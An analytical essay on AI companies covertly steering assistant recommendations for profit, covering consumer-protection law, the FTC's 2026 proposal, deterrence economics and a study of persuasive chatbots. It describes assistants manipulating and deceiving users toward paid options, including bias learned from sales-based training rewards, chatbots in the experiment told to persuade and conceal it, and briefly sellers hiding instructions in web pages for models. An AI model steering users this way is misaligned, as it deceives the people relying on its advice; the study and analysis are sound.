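# The economics of deterring covert commercial manipulation by AI companies

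## What is hidden commercial steering by an AI company, and is it illegal?

People ask AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude for help with purchases, such as which laptop suits a student or which insurer will take an old car. The assistant often replies with a short list or a single name, where a search engine would have given a page of links. The company that runs the assistant can earn money from that reply by selling advertising, taking a commission when the user buys, or recommending its own product. If it secretly favors the options that earn it more, users rely on advice that they wrongly believe is impartial. Whether the law deters a company from doing this depends on how the profit compares with the expected penalty, which is the penalty multiplied by the chance of having to pay it.

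### What counts as hidden steering

Hidden steering occurs when an AI product appears to give impartial advice but moves users' choices toward what makes the company money, without telling them. A labelled advertisement doesn't count, because users can see that it is an advertisement. Nor does a car maker's sales chatbot that recommends the maker's own cars, because nobody takes it for a neutral adviser.

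Sellers can also manipulate an assistant from outside the AI company. They write web pages in the style that language models tend to cite, or hide instructions in a page's text in the hope that a model will follow them. The user still gets biased advice, but the seller benefits, and the AI company is closer to a victim than a culprit unless it notices the manipulation and starts charging sellers for it.

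Honest error is harder to distinguish from hidden steering, because a single bad recommendation looks the same whatever caused it. Models state falsehoods with confidence, which engineers call hallucination, and they may recommend a discontinued product or invent a discount. The difference should begin to show over many answers, since there is no particular reason for errors to favour the sellers who pay. Even then, a pattern of favouring those sellers proves little by itself, because a model trained on a lot of text about famous brands will name those brands, and they are often the ones with advertising budgets.

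Steering can meet this definition whatever the company intended and whether or not the user loses anything. A steered user may still end up with a good hotel. Three cases show what the definition includes and excludes.

The simplest way for a company to steer users covertly is through the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before the user's first message. For example, the company could tell the model to put a partner's hotels at the top of any list and not to mention the partnership. Because that instruction is written down, an investigator could later read it.

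Steering can also arise without any written instruction. Companies improve their models by reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers, a scoring system grades them, and training makes high-scoring answers more common. If the score includes whether the user went on to buy through a link that earns the company a fee, answers that name fee-paying sellers will score better on average than answers that name other sellers or advise against buying. After enough rounds, the model favours the paying sellers, though no employee asked for it and perhaps none has noticed. This still meets the definition of hidden commercial steering, which depends on how the product affects users' choices. It is harder to decide who should be responsible for steering that nobody ordered, and the law on that question is less settled.

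An undisclosed commission that doesn't affect the ranking is a concealed conflict of interest, not hidden steering. Suppose the company collects three per cent from whichever shop makes the sale and doesn't tell the user, but the part of the system that ranks products never sees the commission data. The commission then hasn't changed what the user chooses. The distinction is narrow, though. A commission that every shop pays equally gives the company no reason to favour one shop over another, but it still gives the company a reason to encourage buying. Only the company can readily check whether the ranking ignores the commission.

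### How assistants earn money from recommendations

OpenAI began showing ads in ChatGPT in February 2026, at first to adults in the United States who used the free version or Go, its cheapest subscription. In the posts introducing the ads, the company promised "answer independence", meaning that ads would not influence ChatGPT's answers. Ads would be labeled and appear below the answer, separate from it. Advertisers would receive totals, such as views and clicks, but not conversations. OpenAI said its system chooses ads by matching them to the topic of the conversation, and can also use the user's past chats and earlier reactions to ads.

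On that description, the conversation influences the ad, and not the reverse. The promise is that answers are independent of advertisers. It is unclear whether this also rules out training on revenue, which would teach the model which conversations make money without giving any advertiser a say over an answer. OpenAI's statement that it optimises answers for what is most helpful to the user suggests that such training is ruled out, but this is the company's own account of its system.

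Google has placed ads in AI Overviews, the generated summaries at the top of its search results, since October 2024, and in 2025 it began testing them in AI Mode, the conversational version of its search engine. Google matches these ads to both the user's query and the content of the summary. The ads are labeled "Sponsored", but they can appear inside the generated text as well as above or below it, so readers rely more on the label to tell the two apart than they do in ChatGPT. Anthropic, by contrast, announced in February 2026 that Claude would carry no ads.

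Commissions are the less visible source of income. In September 2025, OpenAI launched Instant Checkout, which let users buy things inside ChatGPT and charged merchants a fee on each completed sale. OpenAI said the fee did not influence which products ChatGPT showed. But it also said that when several merchants sold the same product, ChatGPT ranked them partly by whether they had enabled Instant Checkout, and it gave the user's convenience as the reason. Whatever its purpose, a factor like that sends some sales toward merchants who pay the fee. OpenAI disclosed the factor in its launch announcement, but whether a notice so far from the moment of purchase is enough is a legal question.

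As of early December 2026, no court or regulator had publicly found that a large AI company covertly steered its assistant's answers for money. Everything that follows about AI companies therefore concerns the temptation to do this and the rules against it, not a proven practice.

### The laws that already apply

In the United States, the main prohibition is Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which forbids "unfair or deceptive" business practices. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the federal consumer protection agency, enforces it. *FTC Proposes New Policy on AI Accuracy* (2026), from the US law firm Spencer Fane, sets out the test for deception, which dates from 1983. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer on a point that matters to their decision, including through implied claims or half-truths. Misleading even a small share of customers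 can be enough, and the FTC need not weigh the injury against any benefits, as it must to find a practice unfair.

The secret instruction to favour a partner clearly meets this test. The user falsely believes that nobody paid for the top place on the list, and that belief bears on how they are about to spend money. FTC staff took a similar view of search engines in letters of 2002 and 2013, telling search companies to make paid results distinguishable from natural ones. In the 2013 letters, they extended the principle to voice assistants and future forms of search.

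A public promise makes the FTC's job even easier. If ads did influence ChatGPT's answers, OpenAI's statement that they don't would be false, and the FTC could base its case on that statement. Without such a statement, the FTC would have to prove that the company made an implied claim, which means arguing over what users expect.

It is less certain that an undisclosed commission is illegal if it doesn't affect the AI's ranking. Under the FTC's endorsement guides, reviewers should disclose a payment from the seller if it might change how much weight readers give the review, even if the review is sincere. By analogy, an undisclosed commission could be deceptive even if it changed no recommendations. The law would then cover some conduct that falls outside the definition of hidden steering.

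An authority that proves a violation, or threatens to, can act against the company in several ways. A civil penalty is money that a company pays the state for breaking a law or an order, without a criminal conviction. Disgorgement is an order to hand over the profit from the violation. A consent order is a settlement that binds the company to stated conduct, usually without an admission of fault, and the authority can punish a breach.

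In the European Union, the main law against hidden commercial steering is the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005, which applies through national laws. It forbids misleading statements and omissions, including a trader's failure to make clear the commercial intent of a practice. An annex lists practices that are always unlawful, even without proof that they affected anyone's decision. A 2019 amendment added to this list the practice of giving search results without clearly disclosing paid advertisements or payments made specifically for a higher ranking. According to a recital, such payment can be indirect, for example a higher commission on each sale, if it leads specifically to a higher ranking. An AI company that accepted extra payment from a hotel to list it first in an answer, without disclosing this, would seem to fall under the listed item. A flat commission that doesn't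 affect the order falls outside it, so an authority would have to argue that failing to disclose the commission was a misleading omission. A company could dispute whether a sentence in a chatbot's reply is a "search result", although the directive defines ranking broadly enough to cover any technical means of giving one product prominence over another.

The EU's AI Act has a ban that sounds more apt and is in fact narrower. Since February 2025, Article 5 has prohibited AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, but only under further conditions, all of which an authority must establish:

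- the technique has the aim or the effect of materially distorting people's behaviour, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision;
- it leads them to a decision that they would not otherwise have taken;
- the decision causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

The words "or the effect" help the ban reach models trained with sales as the reward, where nobody may have intended the manipulation, but the word "purposefully" makes those cases harder. The requirement of significant harm is the main obstacle. Paying twelve euros too much for headphones hardly qualifies, and the ban covers harm to a person or a group, so an authority would have to argue that many small losses add up. Steering someone toward an unsuitable loan or a useless treatment would more plausibly qualify. A recital also exempts ordinary advertising that complies with other law, which leaves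 most shopping cases to the rules on unfair practices.

### The FTC's proposal of July 2026

On 1 July 2026 the FTC released a proposed policy statement on the steering of AI outputs. A policy statement explains how an agency interprets a law it already enforces. This one was prompted by an executive order of December 2025, not by commercial favouritism. The order directed the agency to address state laws that require companies to change their models' "truthful outputs". In its announcement, the FTC (2026) discussed companies that distort outputs for undisclosed ideological ends, and said that Colorado's Artificial Intelligence Act appears to coerce them into doing so. According to the agency, a company that alters its outputs to comply with such a law could still be deceiving its customers, and federal law would override the state law.

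The FTC's argument applies more broadly than to its immediate target. Frankfurt Kurnit's *FTC Seeks Comment on AI Accuracy Policy Statement* (2026) summarises the agency's starting point, which is that AI companies have for years marketed their products, expressly or by implication, as tools that give the best answer the technology allows. Consumers rely on this. According to Spencer Fane, the FTC cites data suggesting that people accept AI answers without checking them more than 90 per cent of the time. A company that then designs its system to serve some other goal, without telling anyone, has broken the implied promise. Reed Smith's *FTC Proposes Policy Prohibiting Deceptive Steering of AI Products and Services* (2026) quotes the central sentence, which concerns companies that steer outputs "toward unexpected objectives" and away from the goals that users have set or could reasonably expect.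 The agency considers such companies likely to deceive unless they give adequate disclaimers.

That sentence isn't limited to ideology. Reed Smith notes that the FTC names profit among the possible reasons for steering, and that the legal result is the same whatever the reason. Spencer Fane also reads the proposal as treating the profit motive the same as public pressure, employees' politics and compliance with a state law. A hidden instruction to favour a partner's hotels is clearly an unexpected objective. It arguably fits better than the FTC's own examples, because people can disagree about whether correcting for "historical injustices" makes an answer worse, but hardly any traveller wants a hotel list sorted by what the hotels pay.

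The reasoning applies less clearly to training that rewards sales. Frankfurt Kurnit describes the target as a deliberate design decision to put another objective above accuracy, and the FTC excludes wrong answers that come from technical limits. A model that learned favouritism from a badly chosen training score falls somewhere between the two. The company chose the score, but it could say that it meant to measure customer satisfaction and that the bias was an unintended defect. Section 5 itself does not require proof that a company meant to deceive, so it may cover cases that the new statement leaves in doubt. A commission that does not affect the ranking does not make the answer worse, and for that case the proposal adds little to what the endorsement guides already imply.

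The proposal is most specific about disclosure. A line in the terms of service is not enough, nor is a single notice that is later moved to the fine print. The further a practice departs from what users expect, the more prominent and persistent the notice must be. By that standard, a company that sells places in its recommendations would probably need to label the recommendation itself, and disclosing a ranking factor only in a launch announcement might not be enough.

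### The free-speech objection

Critics of the proposal argue that it would make a federal agency the judge of what AI systems may say. Three digital-rights organisations, Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), make this case in their *Comments* (2026). After a model's initial training on text, developers teach it how to behave, partly from people's ratings of its answers. The groups argue that this stage consists entirely of human choices, so there is no unaltered model for the FTC to send developers back to. They compare those choices with editing. The Supreme Court held in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) that social media platforms express themselves when they select and arrange other people's posts, and in 2011 it gave video games full protection under the First Amendment, the free-speech clause of the US constitution. The groups argue that to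 punish "inaccurate" steering, an agency must examine what a model said and decide what it should have said. In their view, the FTC's examples treat one side of a political dispute as wrong.

They ask the reader to imagine the same policy for newspapers, under which a paper that claims to report the truth but follows an undisclosed ideology would have to change its editing or print a warning that the government considers prominent enough. Keith Fentonmiller cites a precedent in Techdirt's *The FTC's National Nanny Returns* (2026). In 2004 the FTC declined to treat Fox News's slogan "Fair and Balanced" as false advertising, because the agency's chairman at the time thought the public should judge the content of news. Fentonmiller also points out that the proposal does not identify any deceived consumer.

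This objection is serious for action against ideological steering but much weaker for action against paid steering, partly because of what the critics themselves accept. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF accept that the FTC may pursue specific false statements tied to concrete commercial injuries, and that it keeps its authority over marketing claims. They also accept that the government can generally compel a business to disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial information", a standard from a 1985 Supreme Court case. The fact that a hotel pays ten per cent for its place on a list is information of this kind. A company can disclose it without confessing to any ideology, and no official has to decide which hotel is best. The court decisions on search rankings protect the provider's judgment of relevance and quality, which a place sold to the highest bidder does not reflect.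 Misleading commercial speech also has no First Amendment protection under the Supreme Court's case law.

The commercial case is harder to prove when a company steers users toward its own products. The same groups write that the FTC "may not regulate the substance of what their systems say", and the company could use that limit as a defense. Suppose an assistant always recommends its maker's email service. The maker can reply that it sincerely thinks the service is the best, which is an opinion, and there is no invoice from a partner to disprove it. An investigator would need internal records showing that the company expected a rival's product to serve the user better, or that it had set the preference with revenue in mind.

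In *Truth Isn't a Factory Setting* (2026), the law firm ZwillGen raises a technical objection to the FTC's approach. The FTC would judge a system by whether its maker designed it to "produce a worse output in service of another objective", but the firm argues that most requests have no best output to measure against. It asked three leading models for the three most influential Americans of the 20th century. All three named Franklin Roosevelt and Martin Luther King, but ChatGPT added Albert Einstein while Claude and Gemini added Henry Ford, and none of them was wrong. The best hotel in Lisbon is just as poorly defined. But someone alleging paid steering needs only to compare what the assistant recommended with what the same assistant would have recommended had nobody paid, which doesn't require knowing the best answer. If the steering comes from a line in a system prompt, an investigator could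 in principle make this comparison easily by deleting the line and asking again. If it comes from training that rewarded sales, the comparison is much harder, because the company may never have trained a version of the model without that reward.

For the same reason, one alternative that the three advocacy groups propose would only partly help. They suggest that a law requiring companies to publish their system prompts might survive constitutional review, since the text already exists and publishing it doesn't commit anyone to an opinion. Publication would expose the hotel instruction, but not a preference that a model acquired in training, because that preference doesn't appear in any prompt.

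ZwillGen wants the FTC to keep its established method of asking what a company claims about its system and whether the company can back the claim with evidence. That may well be enough to address commercial steering, at least by companies that have publicly promised that money won't influence their answers.

### Where the proposal stands

The FTC published its *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) in the Federal Register, the US government's official journal, on 7 July 2026 and accepted comments until 31 July. At the end of August, the Register still listed it as a proposal with no effective date, and the FTC is not known to have adopted a final version since.

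Adopting the statement would change less than the debate suggests, because, as Frankfurt Kurnit stresses, it is not a rule and creates no legal obligations by itself. Courts would interpret Section 5 themselves and might or might not find the FTC's reading persuasive. The two commissioners who voted for the proposal, both Republicans, did so at the direction of an executive order, and the firm expects less continuity in how the agency applies the law now that the president can remove commissioners at will. A company considering hidden steering over several years could not count on the FTC's current policy lasting that long, whether the policy favors the company or not. The older ban on deception does not depend on the proposal, and it already covers the clear case of a secret, paid preference in advice that a company presents as impartial.

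## When does a penalty deter a company that seeks profit?

A company may know that hidden steering is illegal and do it anyway because it expects to profit even after paying a penalty. The standard economic method for working out when that expectation is right goes back to Jeremy Bentham in the eighteenth century, and Gary Becker gave it its modern form. In *Crime and Punishment* (1974, first published in 1968), Becker assumed that people commit an offence when they expect to gain more from it than from using the same time and money in another way. He thought offenders have the same motives as everyone else but face different costs and benefits. He meant the theory to cover all violations, from murder to tax evasion. It arguably fits a company better than a burglar, since companies employ people to make this sort of calculation. Only evidence on how companies respond to fines can settle whether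 they behave this way, but if they do, the theory gives the size of penalty that would deter them.

### The break-even penalty

The calculation needs three numbers:

- The gain (G) is the extra profit that the company makes from hidden steering, compared with running the assistant honestly.
- The chance of sanction (p) is the probability that someone notices the violation, an authority proves it, and punishment follows.
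- The penalty (F) is everything the company then pays, including any profit that it has to hand over.

If no sanction follows, the company keeps G. If one does, the company is left with G − F. Weighting each outcome by its probability gives the average result:

(1 − p) × G + p × (G − F) = G − p × F

A violation is profitable on average when the gain, G, exceeds the expected penalty, p × F, where p is the chance of sanction and F is the penalty. The break-even penalty is therefore G / p, and any smaller penalty leaves the violation profitable on average. Polinsky and Shavell (2005) build their survey of the field, *The Theory of Public Enforcement of Law*, on the same condition.

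Working with averages assumes that the company doesn't mind risk, so it would treat a certain loss of $1 billion and a one-in-five chance of losing $5 billion as equal. Most people would not, but Craswell (1999), in *Deterrence and Damages*, considers the assumption usually reasonable for companies with publicly held shares, whose owners can spread their risk over many investments. Deterrence also depends on how likely managers think a sanction is. If the true chance is 20 per cent and they think it is 10, the penalty has to be twice as large to deter them.

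### Paying for the harm or losing the profit

A break-even penalty takes all the profit out of a violation. Much of the economic literature aims instead to make offenders bear the harm they cause. For a given chance of sanction, Polinsky and Shavell set the best fine at the harm divided by that chance, so that the expected penalty equals the harm. In their example, a firm can either discharge a pollutant or pay to take it to a disposal site. If transport costs more than the damage from the pollutant, the firm discharges it and pays the fine, and society is better off than if the firm had paid for transport. The fine therefore prevents pollution only when the damage would exceed what the firm saves by polluting.

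This reasoning counts the offender's gain as a benefit to society. That makes sense for the polluter, because trucks and drivers are resources that somebody could use for something else. It makes much less sense for hidden steering, because the assistant could provide the same useful services with the payment disclosed. Concealment mainly transfers money from users and rival sellers to the company and its partners.

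Stigler (1974), in *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws*, criticised Becker on this point, asking what evidence there was that society places any positive value on what an offender gains from murder or arson. Polinsky and Shavell acknowledge the criticism and write that if the gains from some conduct didn't count, society would want to deter more of it, possibly all of it. Becker reaches a similar result for offences that always do more harm than they bring the offender. If enforcement cost nothing, the best policy would be a penalty high enough to eliminate them, in line with Bentham's rule that the punishment must exceed the advantage of the offence. Because enforcement does cost money, it is normally worth tolerating some violations. But Polinsky and Shavell (1984), in *The Optimal Use of Fines and Imprisonment*, note that even then it may be best to deter everyone if the gain never exceeds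 the harm. In *Punitive Damages*, they mention depriving people of "socially illicit gains" as a separate reason for making them pay more than the harm.

For hidden steering, then, the right minimum penalty is the gain divided by the chance of sanction. A harm-based penalty also deters when the harm is larger than the gain, but it fails when the harm is smaller. Suppose an assistant sends travellers to hotels that are almost as good as the ones they would have chosen. The travellers lose $0.4 billion in total, and the company gains $1 billion. At a 20 per cent chance of sanction, the harm-based penalty is $2 billion and the expected penalty is $0.4 billion, so the company can expect to keep $0.6 billion. A legislature that has banned deception presumably would not accept that outcome, though an economist who treats the fine as a price might.

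A practical advantage of the harm-based penalty is that the authority doesn't need to know what the company earned. This may not help much with steering, because the profit at least leaves traces in one company's accounts, while the harm consists of small losses to millions of people, most of whom never notice them.

### A worked example

A hypothetical AI company has an annual turnover of $20 billion. It gains $1 billion from hidden steering, which does its users $1.5 billion of harm through overpayment, worse products and wasted time. An authority has a one-in-three chance of detecting the steering. If it does, it has a 60 per cent chance of punishing the company, because it may decide not to bring a case or may lose it. The overall chance of a sanction is therefore 20 per cent. All these figures are made up, although researchers have tried to measure the chance of detection for other kinds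 of misconduct.

| Total the company pays if sanctioned | Amount | Expected penalty | Average result for the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disgorgement alone | $1 billion | $0.2 billion | $0.8 billion profit |
| Three times the gain | $3 billion | $0.6 billion | $0.4 billion profit |
| Break-even penalty (gain ÷ 0.2) | $5 billion | $1 billion | zero |
| Harm-based penalty (harm ÷ 0.2) | $7.5 billion | $1.5 billion | $0.5 billion loss |

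Disgorgement is a weak deterrent because the company loses everything it made only one time in five, and even then it is no worse off than if it had operated honestly. Polinsky and Shavell describe a similar weakness in US income tax enforcement. In 1995 the government audited 1.7 per cent of individual returns, and the usual civil penalty was 20 per cent of the unpaid amount on top of the tax. Someone who underpaid by a dollar would therefore pay back about two cents on average.

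Even a penalty of three times the gain leaves the invented company with an average profit of $0.4 billion. The break-even penalty is five times the gain, or $5 billion, which is a quarter of the company's annual turnover. If disgorgement takes the first $1 billion, a civil penalty has to make up the other $4 billion.

The harm-based penalty is higher still and leaves a margin for error, because the company would lose money on average as long as the chance of sanction stayed above about 13 per cent. In principle, Polinsky and Shavell would also charge offenders for the cost of enforcement, but this would add little to a fine this large. If an investigation cost $30 million and led to punishment 60 per cent of the time, the fine would rise by $50 million, less than one per cent of the total.

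Delay weakens these penalties. Suppose the company pays five years after its gain and can earn 8 per cent a year in the meantime. A payment of $5 billion is then worth only about $3.4 billion at the time of the gain, and the expected penalty falls to $0.68 billion, well below the gain. The break-even penalty rises by a factor of 1.08 to the fifth power, to about $7.3 billion. The harm-based penalty of $7.5 billion, which was comfortably above break-even without the delay, now barely deters. An authority can avoid this loss by charging interest from the date of the gain or by acting faster.

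Raising the chance of sanction deters a company as effectively as raising the penalty. If the authority doubled the chance to 40 per cent and there were no delay, the break-even penalty would fall to $2.5 billion.

Actual penalties have often been far below what these formulas require. Polinsky and Shavell cite a 1989 estimate that monetary sanctions on corporate offenders averaged only 33 per cent of the harm, while the formula calls for at least the whole harm and usually several times as much. The estimate left out restitution, civil penalties and private lawsuits, so the true shortfall was smaller. It also concerns corporate crime from decades ago, and is at most a reason not to assume that authorities follow the formula.

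### Why not rely on huge fines and rare detection?

Detecting offences costs the state money, while raising a fine costs it almost nothing. If offenders respond only to p × F, the chance of sanction times the fine, the state can lower p, raise F in proportion and spend less on investigators without losing any deterrence. Becker concludes that if offenders don't mind risk, the cheapest policy is an enormous fine with a chance of conviction close to zero. He notes a similar pattern in English-speaking countries in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, which tended to punish offenders severely while catching few of them, and attributes it to constant political pressure to spend little on police.

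The first problem with this solution is that a company can go bankrupt. At a 1 per cent chance of sanction, the break-even penalty for the invented company would be $100 billion, or five years' turnover. A company with $20 billion of annual sales may be making a loss, so its turnover doesn't show how much it could pay. Once a penalty exceeds what the company could pay, increasing it further has no effect. Craswell adds that very large penalties can backfire, because they give firms a reason to operate with less capital. For example, a large group might put its shopping assistant in a subsidiary that owns very little.

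Companies differ greatly in what they can pay. Polinsky and Shavell (1991) show in *A Note on Optimal Fines When Wealth Varies Among Individuals* that when offenders' wealth varies, the best fine is generally smaller than the wealth of the richest. Their earlier work on fines and imprisonment suggests that this is because the chance of sanction must be high enough to have some effect on offenders with little money. At that chance, taking everything a rich offender owned might deter too much. So a law that has to deter both a small start-up and one of the largest technology companies can't rely on the size of the fine alone.

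Authorities also sometimes punish innocent companies. Polinsky and Shavell show that such mistakes weaken deterrence, because a company compares what it can expect to pay if it cheats with what it can expect to pay if it doesn't. Suppose the authority investigates honest and dishonest companies equally often, one time in three, and wrongly punishes a tenth of the honest companies it investigates. An honest company then has a 3.3 per cent chance of being punished, against 20 per cent for the company that steers. Only the difference of 16.7 percentage points deters, so the break-even penalty rises from $5 billion to $6 billion.

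A court might mistake an honest AI model for a bribed one, since both may favour the same famous brands. Larger fines make such mistakes worse, and Becker mentions that judges and juries may be unwilling to convict when the punishment is very high. If doubling the penalty to $10 billion made courts so cautious that the chance of punishment after detection fell from 60 to 30 per cent, the expected penalty would not change.

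If every violation carries the same very high fine, a company also has less reason to keep its offence small. In Stigler's example, a thief who will lose a hand for taking five dollars may as well take $5,000. A flat penalty of $5 billion for any hidden steering would have the same defect. With a 20 per cent chance of sanction, the expected penalty would be $1 billion, so a company that expected to make $1.2 billion by steering hotel bookings would go ahead. It could then make another $0.5 billion by steering insurance customers, and its expected penalty would not rise unless the larger scheme was easier to detect. If the penalty grew with the gain or the harm, each extension of the scheme would increase it.

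Polinsky and Shavell point out that leaving room for heavier penalties for the worst offences may mean setting the penalties for small offences too low to deter them. This problem is milder if the same investigators look for offences of all sizes. They have to be active enough to deter the worst offences, for which the fine is already as high as it can go, and at that level of activity a moderate fine is enough to deter the lesser ones.

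Penalties can also rise with each repeat violation. A company that has already paid one penalty then has more to lose by violating again, and the prospect of a higher second penalty also helps deter the first violation. According to Polinsky and Shavell, this makes sense only where deterrence would otherwise be too weak, which they think is often the case.

The last limit is that a fine on the company may not deter the employees who decide whether to steer. In theory, a company that faces the right fine has a strong reason to control its staff through pay, supervision and the threat of dismissal. But an employer can do no more than dismiss employees and withhold their pay, and employees can't pay back a loss of billions. For this reason Polinsky and Shavell, using the example of employees who rig bids, conclude that the threat of prison for individuals may be worthwhile even if the company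 could pay the whole fine.

A fine for hidden steering may fail to deter partly because it comes late. A product manager whose bonus depends on this year's revenue is paid this year. The fine arrives perhaps five years later, when the manager may have left, and falls on whoever owns the shares by then. A larger fine doesn't change the manager's incentives unless the company finds a way to pass some of it on to the manager.

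Penalising companies can also discourage them from looking for their own violations. Polinsky and Shavell mention earlier research showing that companies may have a reason not to monitor their staff if discovering and reporting a violation would make them liable for it. AI companies may likewise avoid testing their models for favouritism learned in training without any instruction, because the tests could produce evidence against them.

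### Must the penalty be multiplied in every case?

Lawyers call dividing the harm by the chance of sanction "the multiplier". If the chance is 20 per cent, the company pays five times the harm. Craswell argues that the multiplier is "sufficient but not necessary" for the right amount of deterrence. The usual derivation assumes that the chance of punishment stays the same however well the offender behaves. In practice, prosecutors concentrate on the worst cases and courts give careful defendants the benefit of the doubt. Taking more care therefore lowers the chance of punishment, which is itself an incentive to take care.

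Craswell demonstrates this with a firm that has a 1 per cent risk of leaking toxic waste. A leak would do $6 million of damage, or $5 million if the firm takes a precaution. The precaution prevents $10,000 of expected harm (1 per cent of $1 million), so the firm should take it if it costs less than that. But if the firm has only a 25 per cent chance of having to pay for a leak, whether or not it takes the precaution, the precaution saves it just $2,500 in expected damages, and it will not take one that costs more. Multiplying damages by four restores the saving to $10,000.

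Now suppose that the precaution also lowers the chance of having to pay from 25 to 10 per cent. Without any multiplier, the firm expects to pay $15,000 if it does nothing (1 per cent × 25 per cent × $6 million) and $5,000 if it takes the precaution (1 per cent × 10 per cent × $5 million). It saves $10,000, exactly the right amount. A multiplier of four for everyone would raise the saving to $40,000, and firms would spend far more on the precaution than it was worth. The right multiplier, if it has to be the same for all firms, depends on how quickly the chance of punishment falls:

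| Chance of having to pay without the precaution | Chance with the precaution | Right multiplier if it is the same for all firms |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 25% | 4 |
| 25% | 20% | 2 |
| 25% | 10% | 1 |
| 25% | 5% | 0.8 |

A court could still get the incentives right by calculating a separate multiplier for each defendant. But the careful firm, with its 10 per cent chance, would get a multiplier of ten and pay $50 million for a leak, while the careless firm would pay $24 million. Craswell notes that many people would find this unjust, and that it could mislead the public about which firm behaved worse. Separate multipliers would also give each side a reason to spend heavily on arguing about the probability. If the invented AI company persuaded a court that its chance of sanction had been 25 per cent rather than 20, its break-even penalty would fall from $5 billion to $4 billion. Perhaps for such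 reasons, hardly any legal system calculates multipliers case by case. US antitrust law, for example, triples the damages for every defendant.

How much of this applies to hidden steering depends on how the steering came about. A company that secretly sells places in its recommendations can stop entirely, rather than having to choose a level of care. If honest companies face no risk of punishment, stopping reduces its chance of sanction to zero. Craswell agrees that the full multiplier is right when defendants who behave well can be sure of paying nothing, so the break-even penalty is still $5 billion.

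His argument is stronger against a high multiplier for favouritism that nobody ordered. In such cases, the company chooses how thoroughly to test its model for bias toward sellers who pay, and more testing reduces both the bias and the chance of prosecution. A multiplier of five could then push companies to spend more on testing than users gain from it, or to stop recommending products altogether.

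### Deterring useful recommendations

That last response would hurt users who want a short answer. Any short answer favours some sellers over others, so a company that fears being mistaken for one that steers users could instead list twenty laptops in random order, or never name a partner's hotel even when it is the best one. More generally, Polinsky and Shavell write that when authorities observe behaviour imperfectly, people often take more precautions than the law requires, to lower the risk of being wrongly found at fault.

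A high penalty can lead an honest company to withdraw a good service. In the invented figures, such a company faces a 3.3 per cent chance of wrongful punishment and a penalty of $6 billion, so it can expect to pay $0.2 billion. If naming products earns it only $0.15 billion, it does better to stop, even if its users value the recommendations at $1 billion, because it would bear the whole penalty but receives only a small part of the benefit. Polinsky and Shavell note that raising the fine to make up for errors has this side effect, and that the state could in theory offset it by subsidising the activity. A subsidy for honest product recommendations is hard to imagine in practice.

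Users may also pay for excessive penalties through prices. Craswell points out that when a company and its victims are in a market relationship, customers bear the company's expected liability. He compares a damage multiplier to a lottery ticket that comes with the product: everyone pays more, and the few who win a lawsuit collect a larger sum. If the penalty is a fine that goes to the state, users pay the higher price with no chance of collecting the fine. Calandrillo (2012) likewise warns that enormous punitive damages, which go beyond compensating the victim, can deter too much and raise prices if courts award them only because the conduct was morally offensive. Calandrillo favours punitive damages, even without outrageous conduct, where the defendant has escaped liability on other occasions.

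The risk of deterring too much depends less on the size of the penalty than on whether an honest company can be sure of avoiding it. Craswell observes that if obeying the law guaranteed that a defendant paid nothing, the penalty could in theory rise without limit and still not deter too much. A penalty for taking secret payments for ranking comes close to meeting this condition, since a company can find out whether it has taken them. An honest company can't be as sure of avoiding a penalty for a statistical tendency to recommend large advertisers, because its model may show that tendency anyway. A penalty of $7.5 billion that required proof of a secret payment would give honest companies little reason to change their answers, while the same penalty for the tendency alone would give all of them a reason to stop recommending well-known brands.

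## How much can a company gain by steering, and what do users lose?

The worked example above assumed a gain of $1 billion. The actual gain would depend on how many purchases an assistant can redirect, how much people spend on them and what share the company keeps. Researchers have measured the first in experiments since 2024, but there is much less public evidence on the other two, so any dollar estimate is partly guesswork.

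### An experiment with 2,012 readers

Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) ran the most informative test so far, reported in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*. They asked 2,012 people in the United States who regularly read ebooks to choose one from a catalogue of 5,495 real titles priced between $2.99 and $10. Participants expected to receive the book they chose. The researchers marked a random fifth of the books on display as sponsored, so someone choosing at random would pick a sponsored book 20 per cent of the time.

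Each participant used one of five versions of the shop, assigned at random. The first was an ordinary search engine that put sponsored books at the top of the results. In the other four, participants talked to a chatbot that ran on one of five leading models of the time: OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, and two Chinese models, Qwen3 235b and DeepSeek v3.2. In one of these four versions, the chatbot showed the sponsored books first and described every book neutrally. In the other three, it had instructions to persuade people to choose the sponsored books.

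| Version of the shop | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search engine, sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to persuade, no label | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot told to persuade, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to persuade and to conceal it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

The researchers asked participants which books the shop had promoted. The detection score was the share of their answers that were right, and anyone who had noticed no bias scored zero.

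Putting sponsored books first made little difference, and the small gap between the search engine and the neutral chatbot could be due to chance. Persuasion nearly tripled the share of people who chose a sponsored book. The five models did not differ significantly, so a company could probably get a similar effect from any of them.

The models rarely lied, so an authority that looked only for false statements would have found few. They wrote an average of 67 more words about each sponsored book than about the others, praised it and explained why it suited the reader. They also added caveats about the other books or described them in a flat sentence. These last two tactics had the strongest statistical link to success, ahead of any form of praise. That doesn't prove they caused it, because the models chose their own tactics in each conversation.

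Most participants did not report any bias when the chatbot tried to persuade them. Without a label, 22.3 per cent did, and with concealment the share was 14.6 per cent. Those who noticed bias could usually name the books the chatbot was favouring. The labels and the warning reduced the share choosing a sponsored book by only 5.7 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. Salvi and colleagues suggest that people saw the label as a fact about the book and did not connect it with the chatbot's arguments.

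After choosing a book, participants could keep it or take one dollar instead. Between 30 and 39 per cent kept it, with no significant difference between the versions. Participants then learned which books were sponsored and chose again. The share keeping their book fell by a negligible 1.2 points with the search engine and by 3.2 points with the neutral chatbot. It fell by about 5 points in the three persuasion versions, which means that roughly one in seven of those who had kept their book changed their minds.

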